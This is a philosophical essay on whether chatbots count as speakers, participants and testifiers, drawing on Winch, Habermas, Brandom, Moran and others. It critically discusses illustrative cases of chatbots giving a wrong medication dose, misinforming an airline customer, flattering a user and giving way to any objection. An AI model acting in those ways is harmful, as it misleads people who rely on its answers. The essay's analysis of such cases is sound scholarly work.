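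It is harder to say what counts as a repair. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) distinguishes revising a claim because it was mistaken from merely changing state in response to new input. His example is the judgement that a food truck is closed, which a person should be ready to take back if the window reopens. To test which of the two a chatbot is doing, one could wait until it has correctly said that a museum opens on Mondays, then try two objections, a bare "Are you sure?" and a notice from the museum with new opening hours. A system that treats its answer as a claim about the museum should change it only in response to the notice. Passing this test would meet only part of what Rousse requires, because he also expects someone who makes a claim to keep to it over time and account for it when others ask.

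Schutz's two people share a stretch of time as well as a view of the bird. A user who returns to a chatbot after a week has lived through that week, but their new message directly follows the last reply in the thread. The timing of replies also means less. You can learn something from a friend's hesitation before praising your poem, but a chatbot's delay may only be due to a busy server. Sharing a place is no longer entirely out of reach, since many assistants can process images. De Santis and Rizzi (2025) describe in *Noosemia* how one of them pointed his phone at the bottles in a café fridge to show a friend what such a system could do. The image gives the system some information about the fridge, but the system still isn't in the café with the user.

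Some phenomenologists argue that language depends on bodily experience. Long before children can speak, they exchange looks, sounds and movements with the people who hold them, and feel their responses. On this view, words get their meaning from that kind of exchange, so a system that lacks it can produce sentences without understanding them.

The argument is right about how children start to talk, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to learn what words mean. It is also more convincing for some words than for others. Someone who has never been in pain is missing something important about the word "sore". It is much less obvious what feelings one needs to understand "invoice", which gets most of its meaning from rules about who owes what to whom. So a chatbot's lack of a body is a better reason to doubt that it understands the woman's grief than to doubt that it understands her claim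 for a refund.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo define social interaction as requiring two autonomous agents. At least one of them must actively regulate the contact between them, and neither may lose their autonomy. If one partner in a dance goes completely limp, the other is no longer dancing with anyone. They call a system autonomous if its own processes keep each other going and would otherwise run down, as in a living body. They think things have meaning for an organism because it has to keep itself alive.

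A chatbot doesn't meet this condition, because a company keeps it running whatever it writes. By their definition, talking to a chatbot therefore isn't social interaction. Dennett's robot, which has to find its own energy for four hundred years, would come much closer. Someone who thinks meaning comes from taking part in a language may not see why staying alive matters so much. Habermas, for instance, puts giving and assessing reasons at the centre of taking part. But even if the definition is right, the user's half of the process can still be real. A man who thinks his short story is quite good may decide it is brilliant after an hour with a flattering chatbot, much as the listener on the video link became less enthusiastic about the presentation.

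### LaMDA and the squirrel

In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient and deserved moral treatment. He had been talking to it for over six months, and its replies had described feelings and a wish for Google to consider its well-being. Google replied that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it.

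Miyahara and Shimizu use the case to ask how a good person should respond to such requests. Following Aristotle, they answer that virtue requires practical wisdom as well as compassion, and that someone who responds with the same compassion to every well-formed plea, whoever or whatever makes it, has taken compassion too far. They think that living with chatbots requires skill at telling genuine social partners from artificial ones.

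This skill has two parts. The first is critical distance from what we seem to perceive. When something seems to have a mind, we normally take it for granted that it does, which was safe for most of history because very few lifeless things gave that impression. The second is awareness of how the whole conversation has gone. LaMDA declared that it was a person after Lemoine told it he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. When the writer Janelle Shane asked another language model, GPT-3, what it was like to be a squirrel, it replied that it was very exciting and that it got to run, jump and play all day.

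Miyahara and Shimizu conclude that there is no reason to respond sincerely to LaMDA's statements, because the prompts led it to produce them. But people's statements are often prompted too. A doctor who asks a patient whether her knee hurts doesn't ignore her answer just because he asked for it. In the squirrel example, GPT-3 went along with a plainly false suggestion, which shows that a model's reports about its inner life can be worthless as evidence, but not that the model has no inner life. Critical distance is therefore a good reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't indicate what that evidence will show.

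### A month with Day

De Santis and Rizzi coined the word "noosemia" for the experience of finding a mind behind a chatbot's words. They connect it with the intentional stance, but noosemia happens to users and isn't a strategy they choose. On their account, it arises when a system uses language impressively and users can't see how it does so. They compare users to the audience at a magic show, who know there is a trick and are still amazed. De Santis and Rizzi draw on their own experiences and don't test the idea.

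If the experience depends on not knowing how the system works, it should weaken when people find out. Yun and colleagues provide some evidence on this. In the summer of 2025, they had people chat for a month with Day, a chatbot designed to seem human, and then interviewed them in three stages. Participants first reread their own conversations and marked moments that had surprised or confused them. They then read anonymous excerpts from other people's conversations with Day. Finally, the researchers showed them how Day worked, including its profile of each user, its stored memories and its goals for the conversation. After each disclosure, the researchers asked open questions, such as how knowing this changed participants' view of their conversations.

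Eleven of the 22 participants reported that Day seemed to have its own agenda. All the participants changed how they saw Day when they learned about its programmed goals, but they kept saying things like "Day wanted depth". Some felt guilty after trolling it and relieved when it set boundaries. One woman had built a warm friendship with Day in Italian. When it suddenly forgot everything and switched gender, she felt she had lost her "bestie".

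The participants weren't necessarily confused when they kept talking about what Day wanted. Day did have goals for its conversations, so those who suspected an agenda were right, and "Day wanted depth" is a fair description from the intentional stance. But guilt makes sense only if Day could be wronged. The study also doesn't refute De Santis and Rizzi, because the researchers revealed the program around the language model but couldn't explain how the model produced its sentences. The study was small and had no comparison group, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that such methods provide depth rather than breadth.

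They regard the guilt and relief as evidence that "something genuinely relational had taken place", even though they take Day to have no consciousness and nothing at stake. The feelings show that the month mattered to the participants and affected how they behaved. They less clearly show a relationship, which would normally require something from Day as well. The woman who lost her "bestie" certainly lost something, but we can't tell from her grief whether her "bestie" was ever someone who could relate to her.

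### The experience of being met

People sometimes feel that a chatbot has understood them, and this feeling can be partly accurate. In a second study by Yun and colleagues, Day inferred 20 people's values from their chats, and its estimates agreed moderately well with their answers to a standard questionnaire (a correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Five participants preferred Day's portrait of them to the one based on their own answers. But some participants found Day's reasoning so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves, so their agreement with the portrait isn't independent evidence that it was right.

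Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. But participants distinguished sharply between understanding values and having them. A system could correctly describe how much a user's family means to her and predict what she will do for them, without caring about her or them.

In the television experiment, the mother on the recording had been smiling at her baby a few minutes earlier, but the baby was still upset because she had stopped responding. A chatbot keeps responding, whether or not it feels anything. If adults are like the babies in this respect, their sense of being met depends on how well the replies fit what they have just said. They could therefore have it with a system that feels nothing, and lack it with someone who cares about them but is slow to answer.

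## Social theory and understanding reasons by taking part

A chatbot's reply can be wrong even if it makes someone feel understood. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), the British philosopher Peter Winch argued that what people say or do can be right or wrong only if there is a rule for it, and that one can understand the rule only from within the practice it belongs to.

### Rules and mistakes

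Since 1992, it has been an offence in football for a goalkeeper to pick up a ball that a teammate has deliberately kicked back to her. Before that, it was a good way to waste time. The movement looks the same on video in either period. An observer who knew nothing about football could study thousands of recent matches and find that goalkeepers hardly ever pick up such balls, and that a whistle follows when they do. But this is only a regularity, and an exception to a regularity isn't a mistake, just as rain in a desert after ten dry years isn't one.

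For Winch, someone follows a rule only if it makes sense to ask whether they are following it correctly, and other people must in principle be able to point out their errors. We also need rules to say that two people did the same thing. In his example from the Gospel of Luke, a Pharisee thanks God that he is better than other men, while a tax collector begs for mercy. Whether both were doing the same thing, praying, is a religious question that measuring their behaviour wouldn't answer. Physicists use their own rules to decide what counts as the same result, since particles have none. Anyone who studies people also has to understand those people's own rules.

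The observer doesn't have to join in. Winch allows economists to speak of "liquidity preference", a preference for holding cash, even if no business owner uses the phrase, as long as they explain it through ideas that business owners do use, such as money and risk. A commentator who has never played football can see that a goalkeeper committed an offence, provided he knows what players and referees mean by a back-pass. Dennett's observer could predict that a goalkeeper will kick the ball away to avoid a free kick, but would first need the idea of a free kick.

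Winch also wrote, long before language models, that understanding Chinese isn't a matter of knowing how likely each Chinese word is to occur. Someone could know all the probabilities without realising that they were dealing with a language. This doesn't show that today's assistants understand nothing, because they do much more than count words. *Asymmetric Communication* takes from Wittgenstein the related point that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule for addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can correct you and ask you to justify what you did.

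In a later essay, Winch discussed the Azande of central Africa, who consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. When two answers contradicted each other, the Azande blamed bad poison or witchcraft and went on using the oracle. Winch argued that a European who called this a mistake was judging the oracle by the rules of a different practice, because the Azande weren't treating it as a scientific hypothesis. He was right that the European had misread what they were doing. But someone accused of witchcraft because a chicken died has good reason to complain, even if no rule of the practice supports the complaint. Habermas, who examined the case at length, thought Winch had left too little room for asking whether a practice's reasons are good.

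### Habermas on reasons

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas imagines a professor who asks a student in a seminar to fetch him a glass of water. She can refuse on three grounds. If she says the nearest tap is too far away, she disputes a fact he took for granted. If she says she isn't his servant, she disputes his right to ask. If she says he only wants to make her look foolish, she disputes his sincerity. Habermas concludes that a speaker raises three validity claims, to truth, rightness and sincerity, and that a listener can ask the speaker to defend any of them.

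Someone who accepts or rejects such claims has what Habermas calls the performative attitude. They treat the speaker as "you", someone they can say yes or no to. Another student could report afterwards that the professor wanted water and expected her to get it, without saying yes or no to him.

One might think that an interpreter can stick to reports of this kind. Habermas argues that this is impossible:

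1. To understand an utterance is to know what would make it acceptable.
2. To know that, one has to know the reasons the speaker could give for it.
3. One can't grasp reasons as reasons without judging how good they are.
4. To judge them is to take a position on them, as a participant does.
5. So an interpreter can understand an utterance only by taking a position as a participant does.

Many philosophers hold that to understand a statement such as "The tap is broken" is to know what would make it true. The first step extends this idea to requests. A request isn't true or false, but we understand the professor's request only if we know when it would be appropriate to ask a student for water. The second step follows if what makes a request appropriate is something a speaker could cite in its support, such as that he has lost his voice.

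Habermas states the third step in a passage quoted by Monti (2026) in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*. He writes that we can understand reasons only if we take them seriously as reasons and evaluate them. An interpreter who merely lists what people call their reasons would be like someone who records chess moves without knowing which are good.

A historian who reads old letters can't answer the people who wrote them, so Habermas calls such an interpreter a virtual participant. She has no aims of her own in the conversation and may leave a claim undecided, but she must judge its reasons the way its members do. The argument concerns only the interpreter, so it doesn't show that a chatbot can take a position of its own.

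### Whether understanding requires judgement

Thomas McCarthy and Herbert Schnädelbach, both sympathetic readers of Habermas, objected to the third step, arguing that one can understand somebody's reasons without assessing them. For example, an astrologer may tell a couple to postpone their wedding because of the position of Mars. A reader can learn what astrologers say about Mars and understand the advice, and whether the reason is a good one seems to be a separate question.

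Habermas replies that the reader does take part, because to make sense of a strange remark, we have to explain why the speaker's reasons no longer convince us, and that already involves judging them. This seems right for the astrologer, whom most readers think is wrong, but it is less convincing when the interpreter has no view on the matter.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a case of this kind. A meat-eater at dinner with a vegetarian friend warns her, "You shouldn't eat that, there's meat in it." He speaks from her point of view and needn't have any opinion about whether eating meat is wrong. But he does need to judge reasons, seeing that bacon counts against the dish and walnuts don't, and that "it's only a little bacon" is a poor excuse for a vegetarian.

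So a weaker version of the third step still holds. To understand people's reasons, an interpreter must be able to tell better reasons from worse ones by the standards of those people's practice, but does not have to decide whether those standards are right. This is close to what Winch required of the commentator.

Dennett could reply that his observer already evaluates reasons, since working out what the mouse ought to believe means judging which conclusions the evidence supports. The observer can also learn from the system. If a chess engine wins because of a move that looked like a blunder, she may change her mind about what a good move is. So Habermas can't object that the intentional stance leaves out evaluation.

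The fourth step is more doubtful, because a person can judge a reason without taking a position that others could hold them to. Suppose two nurses read the same prescription, and both think the dose is too high because the doctor has forgotten how little the patient weighs. The first is studying how doctors prescribe, and she predicts that the pharmacist will query the dose. The second has to give the patient the drug. Both understand the doctor's reasoning equally well and judge it the same way, but only the second has to decide what to do about it. If she gives the drug, others can ask her why she went along with the prescription, and if she refuses, she owes the doctor an explanation.

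Participants therefore differ from observers mainly in what they become responsible for when they accept or reject a claim. Robert Brandom's theory of language explains this responsibility, which Habermas's argument about understanding does not.

### Keeping score

Someone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom argues that a person who says the same words differs from the parrot in knowing what follows from them, such as that the thing is coloured and that it isn't green. The person has made a move in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

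Each move in this game changes what the players have to do and what they may do. If I tell you that the last train leaves at eleven, I undertake a commitment to defend the claim if you challenge it and to accept what follows from it, such as that you can't get home by train at midnight. I may also have an entitlement to the claim, which is the right to make it, for example because I checked the timetable. Others normally assume that I am entitled until they have a reason to doubt it. If you pass the claim on and someone questions it, you can refer them to me.

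To understand each other, speakers have to keep track of all this. Brandom calls it scorekeeping, an idea he takes from the philosopher David Lewis, who compared a conversation to a baseball game. There is no official scoreboard. Each of us keeps a score for the other, and the scores may differ because you may know that the timetable changed yesterday when I don't.

Brandom revises Dennett's account. Dennett's interpreter attributes beliefs to predict what a system will do, while Brandom's scorekeeper attributes commitments, which settle what a speaker ought to accept. This helps with the boy at the lemonade stand who gave too little change. Brandom can say that the boy acknowledges one sum, but the price and the coin he received commit him to another. The drawback is that we can't predict from this commitment which coins he will hand over.

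Brandom also changes who does the interpreting. Dennett's observer can interpret a thermostat from outside, though the thermostat interprets nothing, while Brandom's speakers interpret one another. Brandom thinks a simple system gets whatever meaning it has from its interpreter, whereas people who keep score on each other give their own words meaning. He can therefore draw a real distinction between people and thermostats without Searle's appeal to consciousness. On his account, whether a language model gives its own words meaning depends on whether it keeps score or only produces words for others to score.

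### A dose of paracetamol

Suppose a woman is looking after her father, who has back pain and weighs 45 kilograms. She asks a chatbot how many 500-milligram paracetamol tablets he can take. The usual maximum for adults is eight a day, but people who weigh less than 50 kilograms may need a lower limit. The following assessment treats the chatbot as a speaker, to see how far that approach works.

| Move | What the chatbot is committed to | What others may rely on |
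|---|---|---|
| The daughter gives her father's weight and asks for the limit | Nothing yet | The chatbot may rely on the weight she gives |
| The chatbot recommends up to eight tablets a day | Eight tablets a day are safe for a man of 45 kg | She may rely on this unless she has reason to doubt it |
| She tells her brother, who is taking over for the weekend | No change | He may rely on it too, and she can refer his questions to the chatbot |
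| She finds a hospital leaflet that advises a lower limit below 50 kg, and objects | Still eight tablets, though the leaflet contradicts this | Nobody who knows about the leaflet may rely on eight tablets unless the chatbot can answer it |
| The chatbot agrees with her, withdraws the dose and tells her to ask a pharmacist | Her father may need less, and a pharmacist should decide | She may not rely on eight tablets, but her brother still thinks he may |
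| The pharmacist sets a lower limit | No change | She may rely on the pharmacist's limit and hold the pharmacist to it |

The score works quite well while the conversation lasts. It shows that the chatbot made a real error, because it had already been given the father's weight when it recommended eight tablets. It also explains why the chatbot was right to retract its recommendation, since the leaflet gave a reason against the dose and the chatbot had no answer to it.

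But withdrawing a claim doesn't cancel the permission the speaker has already given others to rely on it. If a family doctor had recommended the dose and then discovered her mistake, she would have to find out who else had heard the recommendation and make sure someone warned the brother. She would also have to correct the father's notes, and the family could remind her of the mistake next month.

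The chatbot's part in the exchange ends with its last reply. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* discusses a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, accepts a correction and apologises. Asked again in a new conversation, it may give the same wrong answer. Even a product that stores notes between conversations would normally have no record of the leaflet if the daughter's brother asked the same question from his own account.

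He might also receive a different number, because these systems generate their words partly at random. If two doctors recommended different doses, they would disagree, and each would have to defend their dose or give it up. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that this randomness doesn't amount to choice, and that a language model doesn't own its outputs as commitments. On that view, the second column of the table should have been empty from the start, and it is hard to say what the daughter was relying on when she told her brother.

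### Who owes the correction

The daughter should certainly ring her brother, because she told him the dose. But that doesn't establish who owed *her* a correct answer.

Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots create a new kind of responsibility gap. The usual kind arises when a machine that learns causes harm and no human can properly answer for it. The standard examples are self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Löhr points out that statements, promises and orders always create commitments and entitlements between particular people. The daughter therefore seems to have a claim on whoever told her that eight tablets were safe, even if her father comes to no harm, but there may be nobody she can make it against.

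One candidate is the company that runs the chatbot. On a proxy account, the company speaks through its chatbot as a government speaks through an ambassador. Löhr argues that such accounts can't close the gap, but a Canadian case suggests that they sometimes can. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could apply for one after his trip. When he did, the airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

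The airline could have honored the chatbot's statement by giving Moffatt the reduced fare. But the company behind a general-purpose chatbot can't make eight tablets safe for a man of 45 kilograms. It can compensate the family if he is harmed, and perhaps it should, but it never had a view about his dose that it could defend or take back. So Löhr's objection is stronger for statements of fact than for statements about what the company will do.

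A company could also announce that it accepts responsibility for everything its chatbot says. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) explains why this would give the daughter only half of what she needs. It allows that a chatbot's output may count as an assertion by proxy if people have authorised or adopted it, but distinguishes the grounds for a claim from responsibility for it. Either can exist without the other. In the score above, the leaflet supplied grounds for a lower limit, and the pharmacist accepted responsibility for setting one. A company that accepted responsibility for the eight-tablet dose without checking it would still have no grounds for recommending it.

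Löhr concludes that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, which leads to a dilemma. Either chatbots don't really speak and we are wrong about what they produce, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility to cover them.

The first option is close to the view of Hattiangadi and Schoubye that these outputs are meaningless. A weaker version is that the outputs have meaning but nobody asserts them, like a page of a medical handbook blown into the garden. The daughter could read the page and even check it, but she would have no one to complain to if it was wrong. The comparison fits the chatbot fairly well, except that somebody wrote the page and meant what they wrote.

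### Whether a chatbot can take part

Broadening responsibility makes sense only if chatbots are participants of some kind, and Leighton thinks they are. In one of his examples, a user asks about Paris, then explains that they meant Paris, Texas, and the chatbot apologises and answers again. For Leighton, a system that can take up a question, repair a misunderstanding and correct its answer takes part in linguistic practice, whether or not it has intentions. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" communicates without having the complicated intentions that Grice described.

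Leighton distinguishes two ways of taking part in a practice. A norm-sensitive system adjusts what it says to fit the practice's norms. A norm-responsible speaker recognises that the norms apply to her and treats her claims as her own commitments. He holds that language models are norm-sensitive but entirely lack norm-responsibility, and that the two differ in kind.

His evidence for that last claim is weaker than the distinction itself. The repeated mistake about Sydney shows that the correction didn't last, but the model may have understood it at the time. Leighton also says that models contradict themselves when they justify the same thing in different contexts, but politicians do this too. A better reason for doubt is that the chatbot in the dialogue might have withdrawn what it said about the dose just as quickly if the daughter had made up the leaflet, whereas a speaker who takes responsibility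 for a claim sometimes has to stand by it.

Monti reaches a similar conclusion from Habermas's theory. He argues that chatbots lack the relation each validity claim depends on: access to the world for truth, social relations between equals for rightness, and an inner life for sincerity. He therefore calls chatbots linguistic machines, which perform as speakers do but can't raise or defend claims of their own. They also can't revise the norms they follow. If developers ban a word, a chatbot can't use it or challenge the ban.

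The argument about truth is convincing for a chatbot that has never had any contact with the father, but less so for a coding assistant that runs forty tests and reads the results, because the assistant's report depends on what happened in the firm's software. Its sincerity can also be partly checked. According to Monti, speakers make good their claims to sincerity by acting consistently with the feelings they say they have. A developer can see whether an assistant that promises to leave the tests alone does so, even without knowing whether it feels anything.

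Monti's case is strongest on rightness. The student and the professor both had a place in the university, with duties on each side, so the student could tell the professor that he had no right to ask for water. When a chatbot gives medical advice it shouldn't have given, the daughter may well say it had no right to, but her complaint is really about the people who let it.

*Asymmetric Communication* separates people from AI systems more sharply than either Leighton or Monti does. It holds that only people enforce what is correct, that only they are accountable, and that an output has no standing until someone takes it up. On this account, more capable models wouldn't change this, because taking part depends on one's position. A participant is someone whom others can challenge and sanction, and who loses something when others withdraw their trust. The paper accepts that no behaviour could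 show that a system meets this condition, and it leaves open whether future institutions might give a system such a position.

This account explains why the chatbot's polite retraction is so unsatisfying, since the chatbot has nothing to lose by being wrong. But it overstates the importance of uptake. The daughter could ignore the pharmacist too, and the pharmacist would still be right. And if institutions can grant a position, someone has to decide when they should. A hospital considering whether to let a chatbot answer for its own advice would want to know whether the chatbot gives way only to good objections and whether it warns the people it has misled. These are questions about behaviour, so behaviour still matters, even if it isn't enough by itself.

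### Reasons that nobody stands behind

People use what chatbots say as reasons, even if chatbots can't answer for it. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers from the same year on this point. Germán Massaguer Gómez argues that a language model's outputs may work as assertions in practice even if the model isn't a speaker. Yu Zhang describes outputs that work as reasons in our arguments although the systems that produce them can't bear responsibility for them. The brother in the example might settle an argument about his father's tablets by saying that the chatbot recommended eight. The chatbot's words would then count as a reason like any other, but nobody could be made to defend them.

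Murray-Rust and colleagues think it helps to ask where a model speaks from. Its answers depend on layers of decisions about which texts to train it on, which answers to reward, what instructions to give it and how to present it to users, and the conversation adds another layer. Asking this makes responsibility easier to divide. The people who chose the training method can explain why the chatbot changes its answers so easily when someone objects, and those who designed the app can explain why it presented a dose without a warning, but neither group can explain why it answered eight.

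*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) warns that dividing responsibility in this way can lead to what it calls mutual deflection. No single person or company controls what a model says in a given case, so each can point to the complexity of the system and play down its own part. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026), which is about interpretations produced with generative AI, accepts that several people may share responsibility for a judgement, as long as they can be identified. It also requires that reasons for the judgement can be stated and that counterexamples can change it. It warns against confusing this answerability with a system's ability to respond to users. By that standard, the chatbot's quick reply to the leaflet does not yet count as answerability.

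Monti raises a problem that better supervision of facts wouldn't solve. People work out what they want partly by arguing about the words they use for it. If the daughter asks a chatbot whether her father should move to a care home, it may use words like "boundaries" and "self-care", where her aunt would talk about duty. She and her aunt can argue about which words fit, and each may come to see the matter differently. If she objects to the chatbot's words, it will adopt hers, but it has no view of its own to revise. Developers can also change the words it uses with millions of people at once. Monti sees this as a risk of domination. The risk seems real, though newspapers and advertisers have also changed how people talk about their lives, and the daughter can still talk to her aunt.

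In an earlier paper, *AI enters public discourse*, Monti argued that everyone who develops, uses or spreads these systems shares a duty to disclose that a text came from AI and to check its claims. The daughter could do this with one dose and a leaflet, but it is much harder for a doctor who is given fifty letters a day to sign, all drafted by a language model. *Unowned Reasons* calls the possible result "answerability theater", in which the signatures and procedures remain but the people who sign can no longer defend what they have signed. The paper proposes rules for when an institution adopts a text. A hospital could start by choosing a few signed letters each week and asking the doctor to explain, without the software, why she recommended that dose.

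## Trusting what a system says

The daughter first wanted to know whether eight tablets a day were safe, and then wanted someone to answer for the dose. Being accurate is different from being responsible for what one says, since a thermometer can be accurate without being responsible for its readings, and a doctor can stand behind a dose that is wrong. Someone taking the observer perspective asks how often a chatbot's answers match the facts, while a participant may also take a speaker's word for something. So the choice of stance affects what people can learn from a system as well as how they should treat it.

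Philosophers call anything people tell each other "testimony." On the evidence view, someone's words are a sign that what they say is true, and we should believe them as far as we have reason to think such signs reliable. On the assurance view, a speaker who vouches for a claim gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it.

### Relying and trusting

In 1994, the philosopher Richard Holton discussed a drama class exercise in which a student closes her eyes and lets herself fall, and her classmates are supposed to catch her. Holton thought she could decide to trust them without first being convinced that they would. On his account, trust is reliance from a participant stance, which means the student relies on her classmates and is also ready to feel betrayed if they step aside. If she fell onto a gym mat and it split, she might be annoyed with whoever bought it, but the mat couldn't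 betray her. Most people probably rely on language models the way she would rely on the mat. Users who feel betrayed by a chatbot trust it in Holton's sense, whether or not it makes sense to trust a chatbot that way.

*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* treats it as puzzling that trust could involve reliance, because reliance responds to practical reasons and trust doesn't. A hiker with a broken ankle has a strong practical reason to rely on an old rope bridge if it is the only way to a hospital, but her need doesn't make the bridge any safer. Holton could reply that the drama students do trust each other for a practical reason, to become a closer group. That is plausible when trusting means letting yourself fall backwards, but less so when it means believing what someone says. Someone late for a train may follow a stranger's directions because she has nothing better, but being late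 gives her no reason to think the directions are right.

### Giving one's word

Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker makes her words a reason for belief by openly taking responsibility for their truth. Peter Graham sets out the steps in his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay on Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*. The speaker wants her listener to have a reason to believe something. She also wants him to see that she is freely taking responsibility for its truth, which gives him a right to complain if she can't back it up, and she wants his seeing this to be part of why he has the reason. For example, watching your host walk to the fridge for another beer gives you evidence that there is beer in it, but if he tells you there is, you can also complain to him if there isn't.

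*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) likewise distinguishes telling someone something from merely asserting it in front of them. Someone who tells you something takes on part of the responsibility for the belief you form, whereas someone who only gives you evidence leaves that responsibility with you.

This fits the practice Brandom described, in which people refer a challenge back to whoever made the claim. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, reports the argument that this practice would make no sense if the speaker's words were only a clue, because people must themselves defend the conclusions they draw from clues.

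Moran also argues that if words were clues, they would be bad ones. A detective who learns that somebody left a footprint on purpose, to make him believe something, will stop relying on it. Yet we rely on what people say, even though they always speak on purpose and usually to make others believe something. Graham replies that it depends on why someone produced the evidence. When walkers deliberately lay out stones in the shape of an arrow, friends who come along later are right to follow it. Graham's reply seems stronger, because the detective discounts the footprint on suspicion of a trick, not simply because it was deliberate.

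### Whether reliability is all that counts

The usual objection to the assurance view is that a guarantee doesn't make a statement true. Nickel says that merely adding a guarantee doesn't improve the listener's position, because the speaker could be lying, careless or incompetent. Moran and Hinchman therefore require the speaker to be reliable as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on testimony, Jennifer Lackey responds that this makes it unclear what the assurance contributes.

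Nickel's example of misplaced reliance is the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, whose university found in 2011 that he had based much of his work on fraudulent data. His colleagues had believed him without checking his claims enough to notice the discrepancies. He was highly trained, journals had vetted his papers, and he had a reputation to lose. Nickel concludes that where standards are high, as in science, people need independent checks, and assurance then plays a much smaller role.

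Hinchman gives the best answer on behalf of assurance, and Nickel illustrates it with an example. Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are still edible. Suppose a brain scanner correctly shows him that Serena believes they are. That may not be enough, because Henrik has just had food poisoning and wants to be more careful than she would be for herself. If Serena *tells* him they are edible, she takes responsibility for meeting his standard, not just hers.

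This is an advantage of asking people instead of scanning them. But someone who favours the evidence view can accept it and say that Serena's word is better evidence than her brain waves, provided she does adjust it to Henrik's needs. The evidence view can also explain why responsibility matters. Speakers who know that others may hold them to a claim have a reason to check it first, and listeners know this. Graham compares overhearing a conversation to driving on a road with a speed limit. Only the police can punish speeding, but every driver can expect others to slow down because of the limit. Similarly, an eavesdropper can't complain if the speaker is wrong, but has the same reason as the listener to think she took care.

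So the evidence view is right on the narrow question of what makes a belief likely to be true. But people are reliable partly because they are answerable, and a language model isn't answerable in that way. Something else has to make its answers reliable, and users need a way to find out whether they are.

### Two hundred questions about renting

Suppose a housing charity tests a language model on 200 questions about tenancy law to which its lawyers know the answers. A hundred are routine, such as how soon a landlord must return a deposit, and the model gets 95 of them right. The other hundred are unusual, such as what happens to a deposit that a lodger paid by repairing the roof. The model gets 60 of these right, and it sounds equally confident about all 200. (The figures are invented.)

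The lodger who repaired the roof now asks the model about her deposit. If she treats the answer as an instrument reading, she needs to know the model's error rate on questions like hers, which is 40 per cent. That figure comes from a test of 100 questions, so it has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. She also has to assume that the company hasn't changed the model since the test.

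If she doesn't know that her question is unusual, she may go by the model's overall record. Suppose nine in ten of the charity's clients ask routine questions. The share of right answers is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915

The charity could truthfully say that the model is right more than nine times in ten, but this would badly mislead the lodger. A tenth of the questions are unusual, and they produce nearly half of the wrong answers. The same problem arises with human speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that your friends are probably very reliable about what music they like and less so about politics, so it makes little sense to ask how reliable testimony is in general.

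The model's confident tone doesn't help her, because its wrong answers are as likely to sound confident as its right ones. A human adviser who also got 60 of the unusual questions right could help more by telling clients which answers the adviser would vouch for and which were guesses.

| Answers to unusual questions | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, always confident | 100 | 60 | 60% |
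| Adviser, when she vouches for the answer | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Adviser, when she says she is guessing | 50 | 12 | 24% |

The lodger can usually act safely on an answer the adviser vouches for, and she knows to ask somebody else if the adviser says she is guessing. With the model, the lodger has no way to tell whether she can safely act on an answer or should ask somebody else.

One could rightly object that the adviser's vouching is just another instrument reading, with an error rate of 4 per cent. If the model produced the words "I'm sure" for the same 50 answers, those words would be exactly as informative. Developers can aim to make a model's statements of confidence as informative as the adviser's. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) requires systems used in professional work to signal where their reliability is limited and to let users inspect and contest the basis of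 an answer. It does not attribute beliefs or intentions to the systems.

Unlike the model's "I'm sure", the adviser's assurance would still have made her answerable to the lodger. If her answer was wrong, the lodger could demand to know why she had vouched for it. If she discovered the mistake herself the next day, she would owe the lodger a phone call, as the doctor in the paracetamol case would owe one to the family.

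### Whether the answer is testimony

Most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate, so they exclude language models if the models have no intentions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis (Bell 2026), contrasts two responses. One is to revise the human-centred concepts. Ori Freiman, for example, coined the term "AI-testimony" for output that states or implies something, is produced without direct human involvement, and strikes people much as human testimony does. Rico Hauswald redefined "epistemic authority" (roughly, an expert one should defer to) so that AI systems can qualify.

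Bell objects that such definitions exclude too much or too little. If a student hands in an essay that she picked from the output of several language models, it may not count as AI-testimony because a human chose it, even if her professor realises how she got it and learns something from it about Soviet media. On Hauswald's definition, Bell argues, the rings of a tree would be an authority on its age. His more damaging objection is that new definitions do little to settle when anyone should rely on these systems.

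Bell's alternative is to keep the ordinary concept of testimony and reason about an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier, unless the two differ in a way that matters to the question. A layperson choosing between two AI systems on a subject she doesn't understand can ask what she would ask about two human experts, such as which has the better track record and which is likely to be biased. Bell doesn't claim that the systems are testifiers, just as an engineer who tests a model bridge doesn't claim that the model can carry lorries.

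This works well for choosing between systems, because a track record is evidence of accuracy whether a person or a machine has it. But it doesn't work for assurance. Bell himself says AI systems lack sincerity, vulnerability to the consequences of their mistakes, and the ability to be a genuine target of resentment or disappointment, and Moran's account depends on features like these. So the lodger can treat the model as if it were an expert when she estimates how likely it is to be right, but not when she considers whom to complain to.

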